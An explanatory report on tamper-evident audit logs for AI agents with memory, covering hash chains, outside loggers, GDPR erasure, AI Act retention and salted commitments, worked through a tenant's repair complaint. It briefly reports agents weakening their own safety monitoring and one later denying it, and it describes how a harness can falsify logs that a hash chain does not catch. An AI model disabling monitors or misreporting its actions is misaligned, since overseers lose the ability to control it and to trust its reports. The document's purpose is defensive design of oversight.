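In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain reveals falsification by the program that writes the log. In the coding agent aider, that program is the harness, which also passes messages between the model and its tools. They added a hash chain to the harness and made the harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

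Information can also disappear before the software computes a hash. In one of Zhou's tests, converting two different commands to a common format made them identical, so they had the same hash. Similarly, a hash of mem-41 can reveal changes to the stored sentence, but not that the extraction model had already dropped the warning.

A record can have a valid signature and still contradict the log entry it refers to. Zhou created signed receipts in which one field, such as the decision or the time, disagreed with the log entry. The verifier accepted five of them because it checked the signature but didn't compare those fields. After Zhou added the comparisons, the verifier rejected all five.

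### A log written by the software it describes

Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and a second model repeat the check. In all 16, only the harness writes the log, and none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the harness. This arrangement causes errors even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, the log lacked calls that the model had made.

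Careful reading is not a reliable way to tell whether a log has been altered. Researchers changed one passage in each of 115 logs and asked three models whether anyone had altered them. One model flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered logs, but also 42 per cent of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, caught 37 per cent of the altered logs.

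The researchers then added a second logger outside the harness, which recorded every message to and from the model, every program that ran and every file that changed. A script compared the two logs, treating entries found only in the outside log as omissions and entries found only in the harness's log as inventions or changes. The comparison exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with rules fixed in advance and a different model, it found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, though in 15 of them it found calls that SWE-agent really had dropped.

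The second log can't reveal a false result if the harness shows it to the model and also logs it, because both logs of the conversation then match. The researchers tested this by changing failed software tests into passes before the model saw them. Only the record of the programs that ran revealed the change, because it included the failure code from each test.

An operator who controls the second log could also rewrite it. In the later test, the model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the outside log exactly. For a company that rents its model, the provider's copy may be the best independent evidence of what was in a prompt, if someone asks for it before the provider deletes it.

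### Event types and Mara's records

| Event type | Fields | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Batch sealed | Batch number; number of records; times of the first and last; root; previous root | Which records did the log hold at this time? |
| Hash deposited | Batch number; root; who received it; their signed reply; any delay | Who outside the organisation can confirm it? |
| Logs compared | Period or decision; the logs and who wrote each; items found in only one; who checked | Did the log omit or invent anything? |

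The delay field is needed because an operator could wait to see whether anyone complains before depositing a batch, or deposit only the batches that make the operator look good. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* lists late and selective deposits among the threats to a log.

Suppose the association seals a batch every hour and sends the root to a timestamp authority. Its log would contain:

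| Time | Event type | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June, 11:00:00 | Batch sealed | Batch 3107; 64 records, 10:00:02 to 10:59:47; root 5e20…; previous root a9d1… |
| 10 June, 11:00:04 | Hash deposited | Batch 3107; root 5e20…; timestamp authority; signed reply stored; no delay |
| 3 July, 15:20 | Logs compared | Decision d-518; association's log and model provider's copy; prompt hash 41be… and ordinary queue in both; checked by an outside auditor |

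The first two records show that the ranking and decision records existed in their present form 40 minutes after the decision, three weeks before Mara complained. The third shows that the model received the prompt in the association's log, which did not mention the concentrator. No outsider witnessed the ranking, because the association's software computed it, but the auditor can recompute it from the logged values.

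### Where the writer of the log should sit

The main log should come from a separate program that every model call and database change must pass through. Neither the agent nor the memory layer should have the password to that program or its log. Dai and colleagues enforced this separation in their later test by blocking every network route except the one through the logging program. The separation is needed because agents may interfere with monitoring. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

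Some events, such as a filter rejecting a fact or a search dropping a candidate, are visible only inside the memory layer. The memory layer has to log these itself, so an auditor should treat the records as self-reported. The separate program can still confirm which text the extraction model produced beforehand and what the database stored afterward.

Even if a separate program wrote the log, the association would still need to deposit hashes outside the organisation, because it would run that program too. The association also has to decide what the agent does when the log is unavailable. Shaw describes either refusing the action or letting it go ahead and leaving a marker that shows the gap. Refusing is right for a payment, but a tenant without power shouldn't have to wait for a log server to recover, so the repair agent should pass the report to a member of staff and leave the marker.

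## What data-protection law requires of the log

If nobody can alter a log, nobody can remove Mara's health data from it. The GDPR can require an organisation to delete such data, while the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, can require it to keep records. These duties conflict only if the log contains personal data, the right to erasure covers those data, and the AI Act obliges the organisation to keep the same data. An audit log of an agent's memory nearly always meets the first condition. But the right to erasure has exceptions, and the AI Act's duty to keep logs applies to fewer systems and less content than log designers often imply when they say the two laws conflict.

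### Whether the log contains personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone is identifiable if the organisation or anyone else could identify them by means they are reasonably likely to use. The record of the extraction call, ext-88, meets this definition because it contains the sentence "Mara uses an oxygen concentrator at home". The sentence is also health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

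Many other records contain only ids and numbers. A record such as "mem-41, importance 0.40" also relates to Mara, though the housing association might argue that it describes only its software. The association can look up whose memory mem-41 is, and the number helps explain how the association treated her.

Replacing names with codes does not stop data from being personal data for an organisation that can decode them, as the CJEU confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes, kept the means of linking the two, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The CJEU held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments were personal data for Deloitte only if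 it could reasonably identify the commenters. They remained personal data for the SRB, and its duty to inform the commenters about recipients of their data applied whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case arose under the data-protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as the GDPR does.

The association is in the SRB's position because it holds both the log and the tables that link ids to tenants. An outsider who receives only a few coded records may be in Deloitte's position.

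The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write a similar idea into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person. The proposal was not yet law in July 2026, and it would hardly help the association, because the association can identify Mara.

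Deleting the names and ids might not be enough either. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, published draft guidelines on anonymisation. According to the privacy-software vendor Dastra (2026), the draft has three criteria: nobody can single a person out, link records about them or infer things about them. A ranking record without names would still show a report of a dead circuit at 10:20 on 10 June, and the association's booking system probably contains only one matching repair.

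### Whether a hash is personal data

The log also contains hashes, one of which the association has deposited with a timestamp authority. The closest official guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (final version, July 2026). The guidelines were not written for a log like the association's, and parts of them exclude blockchains that a single organisation runs for itself. But the EDPB says its safeguards could be useful for any blockchain with personal data, and its reasoning about hashes doesn't depend on how many organisations keep a copy.

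The EDPB treats encrypted personal data as personal data. It treats hashes of personal data the same way, even if the organisation used a secret key or a long random value (a salt) when hashing to prevent guessing. Once the organisation deletes that key or salt, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original, provided nobody has leaked the secret or broken the algorithm. A well-made cryptographic commitment also becomes useless once the organisation deletes the original data and the secret needed to open it.

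| Item | For the association | For an outsider who has only this item |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output in ext-88 | Health data | Health data, if the outsider can tell who "Mara" is |
| Ranking record with ids and scores | Personal data | Probably not personal data |
| Unsalted hash of mem-41 | Personal data | Depends on whether the outsider can guess the sentence |
| Root of batch 3107, covering 64 records | Doubtful | Almost certainly not personal data |

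The last two rows apply the guidelines and the SRB ruling to cases that neither addresses directly. Someone could use an unsalted hash of a short, predictable sentence such as mem-41 to confirm a guess at the text long after it is deleted. The timestamp authority cannot check a guess against a root in this way, because it would have to reconstruct every record beneath the root or obtain the other hashes in the tree.

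Organisations can't use the design of their log as a reason to avoid erasure. The EDPB holds that technical impossibility does not excuse a breach of the GDPR. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) also rejected the view that a blockchain's immutability takes precedence over the GDPR, calling it a misinterpretation. It warns in the guidelines that an organisation that made no provision for deletion may have to delete the whole blockchain. The association would then lose the evidence about every other tenant to erase one sentence about Mara.

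The EDPB also recommends using other tools when an organisation doesn't need a blockchain's strong protection against alteration, so a timestamp authority is easier to justify than a public blockchain.

### Mara's right to see the log

Because the log contains her personal data, Mara can ask for access to it under Article 15 of the GDPR. The CJEU considered such a request in *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), where a man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank asked which colleagues had looked at his customer data, when and why. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes, and that the bank might need to give him a copy of log data to provide them. He was entitled to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions only if he needed the names to exercise his rights effectively, and even then the bank had to take the employees' own rights into account.

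When an agent searches its memories of someone, it is also consulting that person's data. By analogy, Mara should be able to learn when the agent searched its memories of her and for what purpose, so the "retrieval made" record needs the field for what triggered the search. But the association should be able to withhold the name of a staff member who approved a decision when it gives her a copy of the record.

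If the association erases a record before handling Mara's access request, it can't give her a copy. In its report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers*, the EDPB lists letting people request access before erasure among the good practices it found. This would let Mara keep her own copy of the evidence.

### When the right to erasure applies

Article 17 gives six grounds for erasure, and at least two could apply to Mara. If the association relied on her consent and has no other legal basis, she can withdraw that consent. She can also argue that the association no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for. The other four grounds are a successful objection, unlawful processing, a legal duty to erase, and data that an online service collected from a child on the basis of consent.

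An organisation can refuse under five exceptions, but only to the extent that it needs the data for the purpose in question.

| Exception | Could it cover the repair agent's log? |
|---|---|
| Freedom of expression and information | No. The log is not published and informs no public debate |
| A legal duty, or a task in the public interest | Only if a law or public task requires those particular records |
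| Public health | No. The exception concerns the health of the population |
| Archiving in the public interest, research or statistics | Hardly. Statistics on repairs don't need Mara's name or illness |
| Legal claims | Yes, for records that bear on her complaint |

The exception for legal claims matters most here. It covers establishing, exercising or defending a claim, whether Mara's or the association's. It may also cover her complaint of 1 July, which is not a lawsuit, because the GDPR's recitals include out-of-court procedures when they explain a similar exception for health data.

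The association still has to apply the exception item by item. An auditor needs the sentence about the concentrator to re-run the decision with the missing memory, and ext-88 contains the model's exact wording. Nobody needs the embeddings or the old profile summary for that, so the association was right to erase them on 15 July.

A broader reading of the exception would leave the rule with no practical effect. Any decision might lead to a complaint one day, so an organisation could claim to need every record about everyone until the last deadline for a lawsuit has passed. Keeping records that long may be justified for some, such as a signed tenancy agreement, but it is much harder to justify for raw model output that mentions a tenant's illness when nobody has contested anything.

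Keeping health data in the log can also breach the GDPR even if nobody asks for its erasure. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless one of its own conditions applies, such as explicit consent or a legal claim. An organisation's legitimate interest in good records is not one of these conditions. If Mara agreed only that the agent could remember her concentrator to prioritise repairs, the association may have had no valid basis for copying that fact into a log on 3 March.

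### Deadlines and recipients

Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay", and Article 12 separately gives the organisation one month to tell the person what it has done. It can take up to two more months for complex or numerous requests, but has to explain the delay within the first month. Mara made her request on 15 July, so the association has to reply by 15 August. The last backup that contains her data expires on 14 August, so the association could report that the backups have been erased only on the final day. It should reply earlier and tell her that the last backup will expire on 14 August.

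The reply must also tell her that the association is keeping the complaint, c-19, and the log record, ext-88, for now. When an organisation refuses a request in whole or in part, it has to give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to a data-protection authority or go to court.

When an organisation erases personal data, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A recipient can be a supplier that works on the organisation's behalf. If one provider runs the association's models, it received Mara's sentence during extraction, when the rating model scored mem-41 and when a model wrote the profile summary. The association can find all three disclosures in its log, which is a reason to keep ids, times and model versions after the text is deleted.

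The timestamp authority doesn't need to hear about the request. It received a root from which it can learn nothing about Mara.

### Restricting the evidence instead of erasing it

If the association erased everything at once, it would destroy the best evidence that its ranking had failed Mara. That could suit the association better than Mara, who may not have realised that her erasure request of 15 July also covered the evidence for her complaint of 1 July.

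Article 18 offers an alternative called restriction. The organisation keeps the data but, apart from storing them, may use them only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for important reasons of public interest. People can require restriction in four situations:

- They dispute the accuracy of the data, and the organisation needs time to check.
- The processing is unlawful, but they prefer restriction to erasure.
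- The organisation no longer needs the data, but they need them for a legal claim.
- They have objected to the processing, and the organisation is still weighing the objection.

Mara could rely on her own need for the evidence if the association no longer needed it, but the association needs it to answer her complaint. The EDPB nevertheless suggests restricting data while an organisation is still deciding whether to grant an erasure request, and criticises organisations that lawfully refuse erasure and then leave the data available for ordinary use. The association should therefore move c-19 and ext-88 to where neither the agent nor repair staff can access them.

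The association should also ask Mara what she wants. She may be content with restriction until the complaint is settled, or she may care more about removing her health data than about proving that the agent made a mistake. Her preference does not automatically end the association's right to defend itself, but if she withdraws the complaint, the association would find it hard to argue that a defence is still necessary.

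Restriction permits the auditor's planned re-run, but the re-run sends Mara's health data to the model provider at least 20 times. The association therefore needs an assurance that the provider won't store the prompts. Otherwise, the association would create new copies of the data while deciding whether to erase the old ones.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor how the system works in use. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, which uses the system.

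These articles apply only to high-risk systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that need outside assessment under EU product-safety laws. The others are used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, dispatching emergency services and assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and services. In their July 2026 note, discussed below, two French public bodies stress that the Act applies to agents but contains no rules specific to them. An agent's risk class therefore depends on its use.

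Scheduling repairs is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The nearest entry is the one on public benefits and services, because the Act's recitals mention housing assistance. But the repair agent decides only how soon an electrician comes, not whether Mara is eligible for a home or a repair, so it is probably not high-risk. A tenant's lawyer could argue otherwise if a public authority ran the housing. An agent that decided who was entitled to public housing would be much more likely to count as high-risk.

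The 2024 text of the AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date of these duties for the uses in Annex III. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to start them on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the later dates, the Act would not have required the association to keep any of Mara's records in the summer of 2026, whatever the agent's risk class.

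Even a high-risk agent would not have to store a user's health data in its log. Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets out what the logs are for but doesn't specify their fields, except for remote biometric identification systems. A log of ids, times, versions and scores can serve most of those purposes without including anyone's health details.

### Which law gives way

For a high-risk system, the six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular" the law on personal data. The GDPR does not require erasure where EU law requires the data to be kept. Each law makes an exception for the other, and there are two ways to resolve this circularity.

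On one reading, data-protection law "provides otherwise" only where it sets a specific shorter period for the log. It rarely does, so keeping the log for six months would normally be a legal duty, and the organisation could refuse to erase it until then. On the other reading, a justified erasure request is itself a case in which data-protection law provides otherwise, so the six-month minimum does not apply. The AI Act also states that it does not affect the GDPR, but this doesn't settle the question, because the GDPR itself contains the exception for legal duties.

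Even if the duty to keep logs prevails, the exception covers only the data the organisation needs to fulfil it. Mara could still demand the removal of a quotation that the AI Act doesn't require, though the rest of the record would stay. The two readings therefore give different results only for the rest, such as the ids and scores that relate to her. The EDPB and the European Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the laws apply together; according to the French note, these were expected by the end of 2026.

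Six months may be too short for an agent with long-term memory. If the association deleted each record after six months, the record of Mara's extraction on 3 March would disappear on 3 September. If she had then reported the dead circuit in October, an auditor could have seen which memories the agent used but not where they came from. The law allows a longer period if the system's purpose justifies it. A sensible rule would keep the record of a memory's origin for as long as the agent can use the memory, plus the time people normally have to complain about a decision, unless an erasure request comes first.

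### The GDPR's own demand for records

The association has to keep some records even if the AI Act never applies to its agent. Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, an organisation is responsible for following the data-protection principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. This duty, known as accountability, already applies to every kind of system. The association must be able to show a data-protection authority when Mara's request arrived, what it erased and why it kept the rest.

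Accountability does not entitle the association to keep the erased content. To prove that it deleted a sentence about Mara's health, the association needs the id, the time, the list of stores and their confirmations, but not the sentence itself. The deletion record for request er-6 omits the erased content, but it is still personal data about Mara, so it needs its own deletion date.

An append-only log also fits reasonably well with the right to have false data corrected. The EDPB accepts that a later entry can sometimes correct an earlier one that stays in the chain. If the agent stored the contractor's claim that Mara has no medical equipment, a record that it did so is accurate even if the claim is false, and an auditor may need that record to explain a decision. But the log has to link the correction to the record so that nobody reads the old claim as current.

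### What authorities found when they checked erasure

The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that 32 authorities questioned organisations about erasure during 2025, and 764 organisations answered. Nine authorities conducted formal investigations, while the others mainly gathered facts. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average.

The sample is uneven. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations, and four authorities that approached large numbers had response rates between 0.6 and 14 per cent. Organisations with poor procedures may have been less willing to answer, so actual practice could be worse than the responses suggest. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so many were describing procedures they had never used.

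More than a dozen authorities reported difficulties with the exceptions. Some organisations applied an exception automatically, without examining the individual case. A few authorities also found organisations that did not document why they had applied an exception. A memory layer could easily skip the case-by-case examination too, if a setting exempts the whole audit log from erasure because of possible legal claims. The EDPB recommends that organisations write down their reasoning and involve legal or compliance staff in refusals.

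Half of the authorities that responded on the subject had concerns about backups. Many organisations simply waited for new backups to overwrite old ones. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, because backups protect data after an attack or failure. An organisation that leaves a backup unchanged should keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system it restores, as the association's block on re-ingestion does.

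Several organisations anonymised data instead of deleting them, but some only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. The association would make the same mistake if it changed "Mara" to "tenant 1182" in ext-88 and recorded the sentence as erased.

One good practice the EDPB lists is software that automatically generates a record as proof of deletion. Its separate recommendation to verify that erasure has taken place is just as important, because software can generate such a record even when the deletion is incomplete. The earlier version of Mem0 that deleted one page of a user's memories and silently left the rest could have generated a proof every time.

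### Spanish and French guidance on agents

Two national authorities have gone into more detail about agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's AEPD, distinguishes the working memory that an agent uses for its tasks from a "shadow memory" made up of activity logs. It requires organisations to design both so that people can exercise their rights of access, correction, erasure, restriction and objection. An organisation therefore needs to be able to erase a fact from the log as well as from the memory store.

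The AEPD regards logs as both a safeguard and a risk. They let people trace and repeat a decision, and they discourage abuse. But they can also enable intensive surveillance of the people who use the agent, and someone may leak them or reuse them to train a model. A prompt typed by an employee can be that employee's personal data, so employees may also have rights over the log.

Under the AEPD's guidance, an organisation should keep the inputs, the data passed between steps, and settings such as temperature and random seeds, so that a decision can be repeated. But the AEPD also wants log files limited to essential information, with coded identities and strict expiry dates.

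When several services share a language model, its log collects personal data from all of them. The AEPD advises that a shared component like this record only the origin and type of each request. The full prompts and outputs then belong in a separate log for each service, under that service's own rules. In the association's case, Mara's prompt would be in the repair agent's log but not in the log of the model that the agent shares with, say, the rent department. This removes needless copies, but the association still has to decide how long to keep the remaining one.

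*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a joint note by France's data-protection authority (CNIL) and its national council for AI and digital affairs (CIANum), describes systems in which several agents each have their own memory. A person may not know which agent collected a piece of information, where it went or which organisation to ask. This makes it difficult to correct or erase the information completely and traceably. The note gives the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent but can't be sure that the agent's memories no longer contain it.

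CNIL and CIANum propose that users should be able to see, for every task, which personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, what they exchanged and in what order. They also suggest separate memories for separate purposes, size limits and automatic expiry. The information they want users to see is close to what the "retrieval made" and "decision made" records contain, but most audit logs are built for the operator's staff.

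Both documents are guidance, not law, and the AEPD describes its document as an introduction. But they make it hard for an operator to claim that data protection forbids detailed logs. Both authorities want decisions to be traceable and the operator to be able to erase what the trace contains.

### When a court orders an organisation to keep deleted data

A court can override an organisation's deletion rules. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, who wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. It covered chats that users had deleted and data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

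OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved in October. The logs it had already saved stayed available for the case, and it had to keep preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. For over four months, users could delete a chat and see it vanish from their account but could not tell that a copy remained, and few of them had anything to do with the dispute.

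Under the GDPR, the exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so a foreign order of this kind doesn't qualify. An organisation would more naturally rely on the exception for legal claims, which isn't limited to European courts. It would still have to show that it needed each person's data for the claim, which is hard to do for everyone's deleted chats at once.

An operator can't prevent a court from ordering it to preserve data, but it can limit how much the order covers. A court can only preserve data that exists, so a log without quotations exposes less than one that repeats every prompt. The operator should also record the order as a separate event, because a deletion record marked "complete" would be false if a preserved copy remained in another store.

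### Event types and the records for Mara's request

| Event type | Fields | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure assessed | Request id; ground for erasure; each item kept; exception and reasons; who decided; review date | Why did the organisation keep this item? |
| Processing restricted | Items; reason; permitted uses; who has access; start and end | Who could still use the data, and for what? |
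| Recipient informed | Request id; recipient; what it had received; what it was asked to do; its reply | Did the erasure reach other organisations? |
| Reply sent | Request id; date; what was erased, kept or pending; whether the reply explained how to complain | Did the person get a full answer in time? |
| Preservation order received or lifted | Court or authority; data covered; start and end; what happens to the data afterwards | Which order prevented a deletion? |
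| Log read | Reader; time; purpose; records opened | Who has seen personal data in the log? |

None of these records should quote the data concerned. For Mara's request, the log would contain:

| Time | Event type | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July, 11:38 | Processing restricted | Request er-6; c-19 and ext-88; until the data protection officer has assessed them; access for that officer only |
| 16 July, 15:10 | Erasure assessed | Request er-6; ground: consent withdrawn; c-19 and ext-88 kept for the open complaint about decision d-518, because the re-run needs the original wording; restriction continues, with access for the auditor; decided by the data protection officer; review on 1 September |
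| 16 July, 16:00 | Recipient informed | Request er-6; model provider; prompts and outputs of three calls on 3 March; asked to erase them; provider's reply pending |
| 17 July, 14:00 | Reply sent | Request er-6; erased, kept and pending items listed; backups expire on 14 August; right to complain explained |
| 22 July, 10:05 | Log read | Outside auditor; ext-88; to re-run decision d-518 with the missing memory; Mara agreed; provider's storage of prompts switched off |

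The association restricted the two items before finishing its assessment, so nobody had to make a legal judgement within minutes of finding them. Its written reason for keeping ext-88 was one complaint, so it can't later use that sentence to train its rating model or to check Mara's next report.

If the complaint is settled by the review on 1 September and no further claim is likely, the exception no longer applies. The association must then remove the sentence from ext-88, a record the hash chain was designed to keep unchanged.

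## Keeping a checkable log after erasure

Suppose Mara and the housing association settle the complaint by 1 September. The association then has to remove the sentence about her oxygen concentrator from log record ext-88. If the record's hash covers that sentence, removing it breaks the hash chain from that record on, and the log looks as if someone tampered with it.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a ledger for coding agents that has this problem. Its hashed rows contain file paths, which often include a user's account name, and fragments of program output. The software has to remove anything sensitive before it computes the hash, because nobody can redact a row afterwards. Removing text that early doesn't suit the association, which needed Mara's sentence in July to investigate her complaint. It needs a log that can keep the text for some months and then delete it without changing the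 chain.

### Separating the content from the record

Most proposals use the same basic design:

1. The memory layer encrypts the content, such as the raw output of ext-88, and puts it in a separate content store.
2. It computes a commitment, a value that fixes the content without showing it.
3. It writes an event record with the ids, time, model version, outcome and commitment, but no personal content.
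4. The logging program adds this record to the hash chain. The chain covers the commitment, not the text.
5. When the text has to go, the association deletes it or destroys its key, then appends a new record of the erasure. The old record stays as it was, so the chain still passes its check.

Bindschaedler and colleagues distinguish two checks that such a log allows. An auditor can confirm that a record is unaltered and belongs to a batch whose hash an outsider holds, even after the content is erased. While the content still exists, the auditor can also confirm that it is the text the software logged.

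The record appended in step 5 lets an auditor distinguish an erasure from an attempt to hide evidence. If content is missing and has no erasure record, the auditor should treat the gap as suspicious. The association could still invent a request, so the record should include the request's id so that the auditor can ask Mara whether she made it.

Some products don't erase the audit log at all. According to Loomflow's *GDPR ops*, the agent framework's "forget" function deletes a user's transcripts and facts but not the audit log or the journal used to replay runs. It suggests filtering or redacting the log at query time, which hides the text without removing it. It suggests dropping the journal's whole database if compliance requires it, so one tenant's request would also delete every other tenant's replay records.

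### aiAuthZ and Mandato

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that decides whether an agent may make a tool call. The gateway records each decision as a row in a hash chain. The row's hash covers the previous hash, a sequence number, the decision and a digest (a plain hash) of the content, but not the encrypted content itself. Once a row is older than the retention period, the gateway clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and logs the redaction in the same chain. It never deletes the row. A checking function recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break, including whether a row is missing or altered.

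Kodathala's software passes all 58 of its automated tests, which include edits to the chain, deletions and erasure. This is reasonable evidence that the chain can still be checked after redaction. The main experiments concern authorization. Kodathala exposed 15 models to eight attacks, and the gateway blocked every dangerous call the models attempted. Kodathala reports no attempt to recover erased content from what remains in the log.

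*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a similar gateway that checks each tool call against a digitally signed authorization. Its log replaces sensitive argument values with hash commitments, so the operator can disclose a value later without keeping personal data in every record. The paper gives no erasure procedure and no results, because the system is still under construction. None of the planned measurements covers erasure. They cover speed, missing records, the resources needed to check a million records, how quickly people respond to approval requests, and how many real authorization needs the rules can express.

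Other fields in Mandato's records could reveal a committed value. Each record lists which conditions the call met and refers to the exact authorization that contains them. If an authorization allowed the repair agent to use only one door code, a record that the code matched would reveal the code despite the commitment. Each record also includes a stated purpose, and "urgent repair for oxygen user" would reveal the oxygen use even if the log had committed to that fact to hide it.

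### Why a plain hash is not enough

*Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) proposes deleting the content but keeping its hash in the chain. The paper argues that deleting the content addresses the duty to erase and keeping the hash preserves the log's integrity, though it leaves compliance with particular laws to legal analysis. The hash may still reveal the content if there are only a few texts it could plausibly represent.

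A five-digit door code has only 100,000 possible values, so an attacker who can compute a million hashes a second can try them all in a tenth of a second and see which one matches the stored hash. This works even if the hash function can't be reversed.

Facts written by a model can be almost as easy to guess, because models tend to reuse sentence patterns. Suppose the record shows that a fact concerns Mara, and the attacker tries 1,000 medical devices in 50 wordings each. "Mara uses an oxygen concentrator at home" is among those 50,000 sentences, and testing them all takes a twentieth of a second. Her original message is much harder to guess because the attacker would need her exact words and punctuation.

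A hash of a whole prompt may offer no more protection than a hash of one sentence. When the rating model scored Mara's fact, its prompt contained only standard instructions and the sentence stating that fact. Anyone with the instructions could add a guess at the sentence, hash the result and compare it with the logged hash, repeating this until one matched.

Some published software also uses guessable hashes. A Python audit package offers to replace an e-mail address with its SHA-256 hash as GDPR redaction, according to documentation reproduced by Socket, a software-security company. Anyone with a list of tenants' addresses could hash each one and find the match. The same address always gives the same hash, so a reader can link all of a person's entries without knowing the address. The package's option to replace the address with the word "EMAIL" avoids both problems.

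### Adding a random secret

The remedy is to hash the content together with a long random number:

commitment = H(secret, content)

The memory layer generates a new secret for each item and stores it with the content, outside the chain. While both exist, the association can give them to an auditor, who recomputes the commitment and compares it with the one in the record. Once the association destroys them, an attacker has to guess the secret as well as the door code. A secret of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so testing one door code against all of them at a million hashes a second would take about 10²⁵ years.

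This works only if no copy of the secret remains. A secret stored in the log beside the commitment does not protect a door code, because an attacker can include the secret in each guess. One secret for the entire log would also fail, because the association could not destroy it for Mara without losing the ability to check everyone else's content.

Each item that someone might want erased needs its own commitment. Ext-88 contains one fact about Mara's health and one about her night work. If a single commitment covered the whole output, nobody could check the night-work fact after the health fact was destroyed.

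After the secret is gone, an auditor can still prove that the agent extracted something at 14:02:14 on 3 March and that the record has not changed, but not what the agent extracted. If the association later claimed that the erased sentence was about a pet, the auditor could not use the log to refute the claim.

Mara could avoid that by obtaining a copy of the text and its secret before the erasure. She could then open the commitment herself, and the association would no longer have the text. The association would also have some protection against a false claim by her, because an altered sentence would not match the commitment. However, anyone who steals her copy gets both her health data and proof of it.

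### Whose data a key unlocks

Destroying a key is an alternative to deleting content, but the result depends on how many items share the key. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built uses two levels of keys, both derived from one master secret:

batch key = F(master secret, batch number)

event key = F(batch key, event id)

Here F is a function that always gives the same key for the same inputs. Deleting the event key has no effect while the batch key exists, because the software can recompute the event key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the operator has to destroy or replace the key material for the whole batch. But the software can also recompute the batch key, using the first formula, while the master secret exists. Permanently destroying the batch key would also make the other events in the batch unreadable, and most of those concern other tenants.

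This recorder's chain contains a hash of the unencrypted content, so someone can check guesses about short or predictable content against the hash even after the keys are destroyed. An operator who relies on destroying keys still needs to include a random secret in the hash.

Chronicle's *GDPR Erasure (Art. 17)* describes an audit-log package that gives each person a separate key. Destroying Mara's key would make all her encrypted fields unreadable without affecting other tenants' fields. But she asked to erase only her health data, and this would also remove her repair history from the log. A random key for each item fits her request better but requires storing many more keys. Linera's key tree avoids this because it can stop producing one key and still produce the rest.

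### Backups and monitoring services

As Ameur and colleagues note, destroying a key also makes the data in old backups unreadable. This works only if those backups don't contain the key. According to Chronicle's documentation, destroying its keys doesn't make backups from before the erasure unreadable. AiAuthZ encrypts all content with one master key, so the gateway can't destroy the key for one person alone. An old backup of the encrypted text therefore stays readable to whoever holds the key.

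The association should therefore keep its keys out of the nightly backups. It still needs to back them up separately, since losing them would make all its evidence unreadable. Suppose it keeps these key backups for seven days and destroys the key for Mara's sentence on 1 September. The last copy of that key then expires on 8 September. Without separate keys, the text would survive in ordinary backups until about 1 October.

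None of this affects copies that the association has sent elsewhere. Services for monitoring agents, such as LangSmith and Langfuse, capture prompts and tool calls for debugging, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues. If the association used one, the service could hold copies of Mara's sentence from the calls on 3 March and from every re-run in July, and the association's key never protected those copies.

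The simplest approach would be to send such a service only ids, times, error codes and token counts. If engineers need the text to find a fault, the association can give them temporary access to its own content store. If the service does receive text, the association has to include it in the deletion record's list of stores and get its confirmation of deletion too.

### Identifiers and timestamps that remain

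Deleting the text of ext-88 still leaves a record that an extraction call processed message msg-301 on 3 March. The message table links msg-301 to Mara, and the erasure request mentions health data. A reader with access to both the table and the request learns that she told the agent something about her health.

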